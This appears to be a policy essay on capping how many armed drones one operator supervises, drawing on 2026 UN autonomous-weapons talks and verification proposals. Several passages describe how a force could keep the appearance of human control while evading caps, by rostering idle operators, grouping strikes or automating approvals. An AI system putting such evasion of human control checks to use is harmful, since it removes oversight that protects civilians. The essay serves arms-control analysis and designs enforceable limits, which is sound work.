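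Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and certain other states weakened the final report, but that it still defines autonomous weapons, affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. Presenting the report to the states preparing the next conference, In den Bosch said that it specifies how people exercise control and includes "relevant measures", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

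So the general requirement of human control stayed in the text, along with some measures to put it into practice. None of these accounts mentions the number of engagements, so they do not settle whether that limit survived the final night. The December clause is good evidence that states were willing to discuss such a limit, but not that they agreed to one. The final report is not binding, so the clause would not bind states even if it had survived intact.

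### Whether existing law is enough

The states disagree mainly about whether autonomous weapons need new rules. They all accept that the existing law of war applies. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions.

These duties arguably already limit the number of drones per operator. A commander who gives one person too many drones for anyone to check the targets, and who could easily have assigned a second operator, may have failed to take a feasible precaution. The argument is reasonable but would be hard to use. Someone would have to show after the attack that the operator was overloaded, and without an agreed measure of overload, the commander could always say that the ratio had seemed manageable.

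Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It also argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harmful effects of attacks. Russia regards human control as important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide on its forms and methods. Under that approach, an army that gave its operators ten seconds per target could claim to exercise human control.

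The United States also opposes binding rules and prefers national guidelines. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 it refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The difference matters when an operator is overloaded, because someone who approves a strike after a hurried look may be acting in good faith and taking as much care as the time allows, but has little control over what happens.

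By September the American delegation was more positive about the text. Its main remaining concern was that the text should state existing law accurately and make clear where it goes further, since states belong to different treaties. The concern is fair, because without that clarity a state could accept a policy and then find that others treat it as a legal duty. Pakistan had answered a broader version of the objection well in March, arguing that states should ask whether a safeguard can meet this century's challenges rather than whether its wording already appears in the law.

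Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation. It does not accept that references to control and human judgement create a new legal standard or require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. It also wants to allow autonomous functions, including those for navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand.

Türkiye's concern about constant direct control is reasonable, because requiring it would in effect ban one person from supervising several drones, even during the flight to the target. A rule can allow unattended flight and still require a person's full attention before each strike. Self-protection is a harder issue, because a drone might protect itself by turning away or by firing at whoever seems to threaten it.

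The Red Cross and many states want a binding treaty. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria, one of the most outspoken, told the preparatory meeting that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes.

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a strong enough basis for negotiations but wanted to add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would bring back a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, whose status does not change with their use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily, which may be a lawful target while they are on board, but which an autonomous weapon might strike after it has gone back to carrying only civilians.

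Both rules would also make the operator's job easier, though the ICRC does not propose them for that reason. It takes less time to confirm that an object is a tank than to work out whether a man is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. But the ICRC's paper contains no ratio of drones to operators, no workload limit and no minimum time for a decision, and Russia, Türkiye and Austria did not propose any of these in their statements. The dispute is still over whether the law should require human control and which targets to rule out, rather than how many weapons one person can control.

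### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States already has national guidelines of the kind it prefers. The Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires displays that trained operators can understand and that show what the system is doing.

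The 2023 directive also sets a general limit on scale. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. An operator supervising 20 drones could receive several requests for input at once, and the directive does not limit how many.

The Pentagon's standard sets no maximum ratio of drones to operators, workload limit or minimum decision time. This flexibility is useful because the right ratio for drones guarding a ship may be wrong for drones over a city. But the Pentagon could call either four or 100 drones per operator "appropriate", and it judges whether its own weapons meet the standard it wrote.

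### Two more years of talks

The convention's members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to A News. They made this decision at their Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

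Julien Thöni of Switzerland, the conference's president, told reporters that it settled on the word "develop" for the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

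Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions are fair. The states have moved from listing possible elements of an instrument to developing one, but under the consensus rule, either the United States or Russia can stop it from becoming a treaty, even if 163 states are in favor.

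A limit on the operator's load could still enter the text during these two years. A fixed ratio looks unlikely, given how hard it was to agree on the words "human control". States might more easily accept a duty to test how many weapons an operator can supervise and to stay below that number, because each state would control its own tests. Such a duty would also fit the clause on realistic simulations in the December draft. Russia might still object to rules on how states exercise control. Any state could also make its own test too easy.

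## Writing a limit that can be enforced

A limit on the operator's load, whether in a treaty or in a force's own orders, needs wording that lets others tell when a force has broken it. An invented case shows what each kind of cap would do, and how easily a force could comply with it while giving up the control the cap is meant to protect.

### One operator and 24 drones

Suppose one operator supervises 24 armed drones and needs 45 seconds for each decision to strike. The figures in this example are invented, except the 70 percent ceiling on busy time, which comes from the disputed research described earlier.

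If each of 24 drones needs ten seconds of attention every five minutes, routine work takes 240 of the 300 seconds, or 80 percent of the operator's time. That exceeds the 70 percent ceiling before the operator looks at any targets. If group commands cut routine work to 30 seconds, or 10 percent, the operator can spend another 180 seconds on strike decisions before reaching the ceiling of 210 seconds. That is enough time for four decisions.

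If all 24 drones find a target at once, the decisions take 18 minutes even if the operator does nothing else. They take half an hour at a rate of four decisions every five minutes. Group commands let one person fly 24 drones, but they don't reduce the time it takes to examine a target.

A workload cap of 70 percent would therefore allow all 24 drones, but only four strike decisions in five minutes. Without group commands, it would allow 21 drones if there were no strikes, and 16 if the operator had to decide on one strike every five minutes.

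A **ratio cap** of 1:4 would require six operators. Each could decide on four strikes in five minutes, so together they could deal with all 24 targets in that time. This works only if each drone has a single strike, like one that destroys itself on impact. With five missiles per drone, each operator could face 15 minutes of decisions. On a quiet patrol, the cap would still require six operators, who would have very little to do.

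An **engagement cap** of four strikes per operator in any five minutes fits this case best. One person could supervise the quiet patrol, but once many targets appeared, the commander would have to add operators or slow the attack. The length of the period matters as much as the number of strikes, because a cap of 48 an hour has the same average but would let the operator approve all 24 strikes in one minute, at 2.5 seconds each.

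### Complying without keeping control

A commander with 24 drones could satisfy the ratio cap by listing six operators on the roster, even if one of them supervises every drone while the other five sign in and do something else. The logged ratio would be 1:4, but the real ratio would be 1:24.

Six people at six consoles may not be enough either. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that having a person somewhere in the chain does not preserve human authority, and lists four conditions that would. People must be able to reject the software's output without disrupting the operation, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Unclear or especially serious cases must go automatically to a higher level, and the output must never trigger an attack by itself. The last condition would rule out management by exception. Sending difficult cases upwards is sensible,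 but it moves work to a commander, so the cap would have to cover the commander too. If each of the six operators passes the same commander one case every five minutes, and each case takes 45 seconds, the commander is busy 90 percent of the time.

A force could get around the engagement cap by counting many strikes as one. If 24 vehicles along a road count as a single group, one 45-second approval covers them all, at less than two seconds per vehicle. *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy* (Welsh, 2019) drafts two versions of a possible treaty text. One requires a human decision after a target is selected and before it is attacked. The other also accepts a "wider loop", in which a person defines the class of targets. Under the second version, an operator might approve "tanks in this valley" once, and 24 attacks could follow.

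*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that a swarm attacking several targets requires several legal and moral judgements, possibly within a short time. It suggests that the user should be able to limit how many drones are in a swarm and how many targets it may attack. That control would be useful, but a commander in a hurry could order the operator to set both limits at 24, so someone who is not running the mission has to set the cap.

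Automating the decision is the easiest way around the workload cap. If software approves the strikes, the operator's busy time stays at 10 percent however many targets the drones attack. Management by exception works almost as well. An operator who glances at each of 24 veto boxes for five seconds is busy 50 percent of the time, well within the limit. A workload cap alone therefore gives a force an incentive to hand over to software the judgement that the cap is meant to protect.

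In most weapons with automatic target recognition, the operator still has to approve the attack, but Kayser and Pletsch say that manufacturers could easily remove this step. They give the example of Legion-X, a swarm system from the Israeli company Elbit.

Partial automation is harder to judge. Kayser and Pletsch also describe an aiming aid for the American Abrams tank that supposedly lets a crew engage three targets in the time one normally takes. If a similar aid cut the drone operator's decision from 45 seconds to 15, the ceiling would allow 12 decisions in five minutes instead of four. That is an improvement if the software saves the operator from pointing the camera and typing coordinates, but a loss of control if the operator had been using those 30 seconds to look for civilians.

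### A minimum of judgement for each strike

A workload cap therefore also needs a minimum amount of human judgement for each strike, most simply a minimum time spent examining current images of the target. Automation then cannot reduce the work per strike below that minimum, and the cap and the minimum together determine the maximum rate of strikes. The table assumes the 70 percent ceiling and 10 percent routine work for each operator.

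| Minimum time per strike | Decisions per operator in five minutes | Operators needed for 24 strikes in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 18 | 2 |
| 15 seconds | 12 | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 4 |
| 45 seconds | 4 | 6 |
| 90 seconds | 2 | 12 |

The minimum has a large effect on staffing, so whoever sets it will be under pressure to choose ten seconds.

The operator can also wait out the 45 seconds without thinking, so the rule would have to say what the operator must do in that time. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann propose a demanding standard in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. They want the commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh the likely harm, without relying on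 the machine's assessment or its processing of raw data. Without that information, the commander must hold fire. The operator may also have to take an unmistakable action to start the attack and, if there is any doubt about which target is meant, a separate one to select it.

Taken literally, the ban on relying on processed data would rule out almost any digital camera. A more practical version would require the operator to look at the picture and say what the target is and who is near it before seeing the software's labels.

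*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in civil emergencies, adds that meaningful control depends partly on how the organisation appraises the operator's decisions. An operator who has to explain every refusal but never an approval will learn to approve. The report leaves open how to measure whether control is meaningful or only a formality. Until someone can measure this, a minimum time at least rules out cases where judgement is impossible, since nobody can examine 24 separate scenes in a minute.

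### What the clause has to settle

**Who counts as an operator.** Kayser and Pletsch point out that intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators have different responsibilities in a military operation. If a force could count all of them as operators, it could lower its ratio of drones to operators on paper by adding legal advisers. The clause should count only people who examine the targets, can refuse a strike and have no other job at the time. It should also assign each drone to one operator at any moment, and each strike to one named operator.

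**Which drones count.** Kayser and Pletsch consider the number of drones that can use force more important than the number of scouts. The clause could therefore leave out unarmed scouts, as long as any drone that can attack counts as armed from take-off. It should also cover drones that need approval for every strike, since hurried approvals are part of the problem. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The limit can avoid this dispute by applying to every armed drone that shares its operator with another.

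**What counts as one engagement.** The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons defined target selection as determining that "an individual target or a specific group of targets" is to be engaged. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether this requires the operator to move a cursor over the target, or whether saying "Go" is enough when only one group is on the screen.

A tighter definition of an engagement would be an attack on one object, or on several objects close enough together that the operator can examine all of them, and everyone nearby, in a single view. Two drones sent against the same tank would count as one engagement. A second attack on that tank ten minutes later would count as another, because people may have come to help the wounded. The airfield in the earlier example, with dozens of parked aircraft, might count as three or four engagements.

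A rule that requires constant contact with every drone would be unworkable. Verbruggen reports that swarms have less radio capacity per drone and longer delays than other systems, so operators usually can't expect reliable contact with each one. Some forces also plan to operate without a link to their drones. *GURU* (2026) recounts that DARPA ran some trials of its CODE software without communications or satellite navigation.

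The strictest rule would cancel every attack as soon as contact is lost, but the enemy could then defend itself with a cheap jammer. A more realistic rule would forbid new attacks and let an existing approval expire after a short time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes enforcing such conditions with special hardware inside the drone, which would check each manoeuvre against the approved mission plan and block anything outside it, even without a link. When contact returned, the drone would send a record of what the hardware had allowed and blocked. The hardware could check the time and the drone's position, but it could not detect that a school bus had stopped beside the target.

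Stopping a swarm also takes time, even when the link works. Verbruggen explains that a swarm may be slow to carry out an order, and that a badly timed order can backfire. For example, repeated orders to regroup can scatter a swarm that is already partly split. Sometimes it is better to leave the swarm alone, which operators find hard to accept. Requiring them to intervene at fixed intervals could therefore reduce their control. It would be better to measure how long the last drone takes to turn away after a stop order. If that takes 20 seconds, an operator who notices a child ten seconds before impact cannot stop the strike in time.

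If an operator takes over drones from a colleague, the colleague's approvals should lapse, because the new operator has not seen the targets.

A testing body outside the chain of command could decide how many drones one operator can manage, much as the American nuclear regulator judged the trials of a three-person control room. The commander who needs the drones should not make that decision. Verbruggen recommends extensive tests in nearly realistic conditions, with frequent feedback from people who use the machines in the field. The trial should use ordinary operators and include failed links, lost drones and several targets at once. It should also include many targets that the operator ought to spare, because wrongly approved strikes are the errors that matter most.

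Such a trial has to be large. If operators correctly spare all 300 such targets, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent, provided the decisions are independent. If one target in ten is of this kind, the trial needs 3,000 decisions, or 37.5 hours at 45 seconds each. That is less than two hours for each of 20 operators, which a force could easily arrange. Because one person's decisions are never fully independent, testing more people is better than giving each person more targets.

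For the invented case, a clause might read:

> An operator may approve no more than four engagements in any five minutes. Before each approval, the operator must examine current images of the target and its surroundings for at least 45 seconds. No weapon may attack without this approval. An approval lapses after 30 seconds without contact, or when another operator takes over the drone. The testing authority must repeat its trial whenever the software, the weapons or the operator's duties change.

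### What a force can enforce on itself

A force can build much of this into the console. The software can refuse a fifth approval within five minutes, or keep the approval button locked until the images have been open for 45 seconds. Some weapons already have physical locks. On the Aegis naval system, Verbruggen notes, someone has to insert a key before a missile can fire, and commanders write specific limits for each new mission. Operators of the American Patriot air defence system choose from ready-made modes instead, which leaves them less room to adapt it to the mission.

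A commander who can order a lock installed can usually order it removed, so the force also needs records and penalties. The console can log who approved each strike, when, and which images were open. An inspector from outside the unit can then compare a sample of the logs with the roster. If five of the six listed operators never opened an image, those five were not actually supervising any drones.

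States also have to review the legality of new weapons, and of new means and methods of warfare, while they are developing them. These are called Article 36 reviews, after a provision in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Reviewing the drone alone would not be enough, because the same drone may be lawful to use at a ratio of 1:4 and reckless at 1:24. A state could treat a large change in the ratio as a new method that needs its own review. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* warns that assessing autonomous functions takes a lot of money and technical skill, and recommends that states share information on how to do it. Sharing test methods would also give them a common way to measure the operator's workload.

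### What other states could check

Arms inspectors usually look for a physical difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Russian missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. A drone gives off no comparable signal to show whether its operator is supervising four drones or 24. Even the military purpose of some uncrewed systems may become certain only when someone uses them, according to *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre.

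Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose to check attacks afterwards. They designed their method to prove that a person had controlled each attack, and it works as follows:

1. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves a record. It contains the images the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. Software computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
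3. A sealed device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. The console also sends them to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes at regular visits. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If a strike looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

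The recorded time of the order must be earlier than that of the shot, and the hash stored on the weapon shows that it was in contact with that console. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds that inspectors could choose strikes at random as well as on suspicion. They would wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for months but not much longer than a year. A drone that destroys itself cannot return its glass box, so it would send its data to the control station before impact. That requires a working link in the last seconds of the attack, when the enemy is most likely to be jamming it.

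With small changes, the method could also verify an engagement cap. If one console's glass box holds 24 hashes from the same minute, its operator has broken a limit of four in five minutes, and the inspectors can see this without opening any records. However, a thief who stole the database could also use the times stored with the hashes to see how fast each console was attacking, which weakens Gubrud and Altmann's claim that the thief would find only strings of gibberish.

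Verifying the 45-second minimum would require a record that begins at least 45 seconds before the order. Gubrud and Altmann suggest saving the period immediately before the order but don't say how long it should be. Ratio and workload caps are harder to verify. Drones that never fire leave no record of an attack, so a ratio cap would need a log of every assignment, and a workload cap would need a recording of the whole shift. Few armed forces would give foreign inspectors such records.

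| Limit | What a force can enforce on itself | What other states could check |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per operator | Software refuses to assign another drone | Rosters and assignment logs, if the force shares them; hardly anything from outside |
| Busy time | The console blocks new attacks when the operator is over the ceiling | Almost nothing without recordings of whole shifts |
| Strikes per operator | The console refuses the fifth approval | Times in the glass boxes, for registered consoles and weapons |
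| Minimum time per strike | The approval button stays locked | A sample of records, after a delay |

A matching hash proves that a record is unchanged, but the record may have been false when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order. Five idle operators could lend their identification keys to a sixth, and a force could keep some drones and consoles off the register. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

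Altmann suggests looking for possible signs of a violation on the battlefield, such as reactions that seem too fast for a human, or swarm attacks that split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. If 24 drones hit 24 newly discovered targets within a minute of finding them, and each decision takes 45 seconds, the force would have needed 24 operators. This would justify requesting the records but would not by itself prove a violation, because observers may not know when the drones first found the targets.

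People who took part are another source of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends protected whistleblowers and interviews with staff, partly because these can check loosely worded promises that technical methods cannot. An operator knows whether the other five people on the roster did any work. But a soldier who reports this to foreigners in wartime risks prison, so the protection would have to be written into national law. Gubrud and Altmann would go further and require soldiers to refuse to take part in violations and to report them.

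A right to inspect is not worth much if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no state had ever done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

### "No single number fits every mission"

This objection is correct, but a rule can prescribe a method instead of a universal number.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, reject a single formula for human control for the same reason. They distinguish five levels, starting with the strictest. At the first, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a person chooses among targets that software suggests. At the third, software selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person can only veto the software's choice. At the fifth, which they consider incompatible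 with meaningful control, no person is involved after the start. The first two levels would be the default, but states could agree on exceptions according to what the weapon is doing, where it is and how it works. For example, the third level could be enough for targets that planners have mapped in advance, while swarming or loitering would always be a reason for stricter control.

A numerical limit could use the same structure. The default might be one armed drone per operator, and a force could exceed it for a particular weapon and mission after passing a trial. American civil drone rules already work roughly this way. The weakness is that an armed force would judge its own application, but a low default would at least require the force to produce some evidence before raising the number.

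### "A cap would slow our defence"

A 45-second decision would be fatally slow for some defensive weapons. A missile that travels at 300 metres per second and appears six kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt weapons that shoot down incoming projectiles when people cannot react in time. The weapon would have to protect a place or vehicle with people in it, under human supervision, and could never attack people. If there is time for a human decision, the weapon must wait for it as long as safety allows. Amoroso and Tamburrini would likewise accept a human veto alone for defences such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome.

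The exemption is reasonable because these systems, as Kayser and Pletsch note, stay in one place, have their operator nearby and fire at simple targets in the sky. A drone that roams over a town looking for vehicles has none of these features, even if its mission is called defensive.

Speed also matters in attack. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new, unpublished targeting doctrine. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Altmann, who wants autonomous weapons banned, concedes that against an equally capable enemy, a delay of seconds or minutes can mean losing the target or one's own weapons.

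However, much of that delay comes from a shortage of operators. In the invented case, one operator working at the ceiling would need half an hour for 24 decisions, while six would need five minutes. A force that wants to attack faster can pay for more operators. Extra operators cannot shorten the 45 seconds for the first target, so some fleeting targets will escape. A state that accepts the cap should admit this military disadvantage.

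### "Our rivals will cheat"

Gubrud and Altmann answer this objection in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* They argue that secure records, routine inspections and each state's own intelligence would expose any violation large enough to be a strategic threat, so cheating would not be worth the risk. The argument is fairly strong for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they expect to need large development and testing programmes that are hard to hide. It is weaker for a cap on the number of drones per operator, because a force can break the cap on the morning of an attack by giving each operator more drones, using equipment that inspectors have already approved.

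Treaties without verification have a mixed record. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states have regularly respected the bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body. The treaty against biological weapons also lacks formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its violation notorious. Fast swarms might decide a war, which blinding lasers and expanding bullets were never likely to do, so states would be more tempted to cheat.

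The objection is weaker against a limit that a force adopts for its own reasons. An overloaded operator can hit friendly troops, waste weapons on decoys or miss an order to cancel a strike, whatever the enemy does. A force can avoid overloading its operators without a rival's agreement, and although it loses some speed, it makes fewer of these mistakes.

States could also begin without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they might voluntarily give the hashes to a trusted intermediary. If a state were later accused of letting its drones attack unsupervised, the intermediary could confirm that the state's recording of the attack was authentic. A voluntary arrangement may be the most that is possible for now, since Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing binding rules in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).
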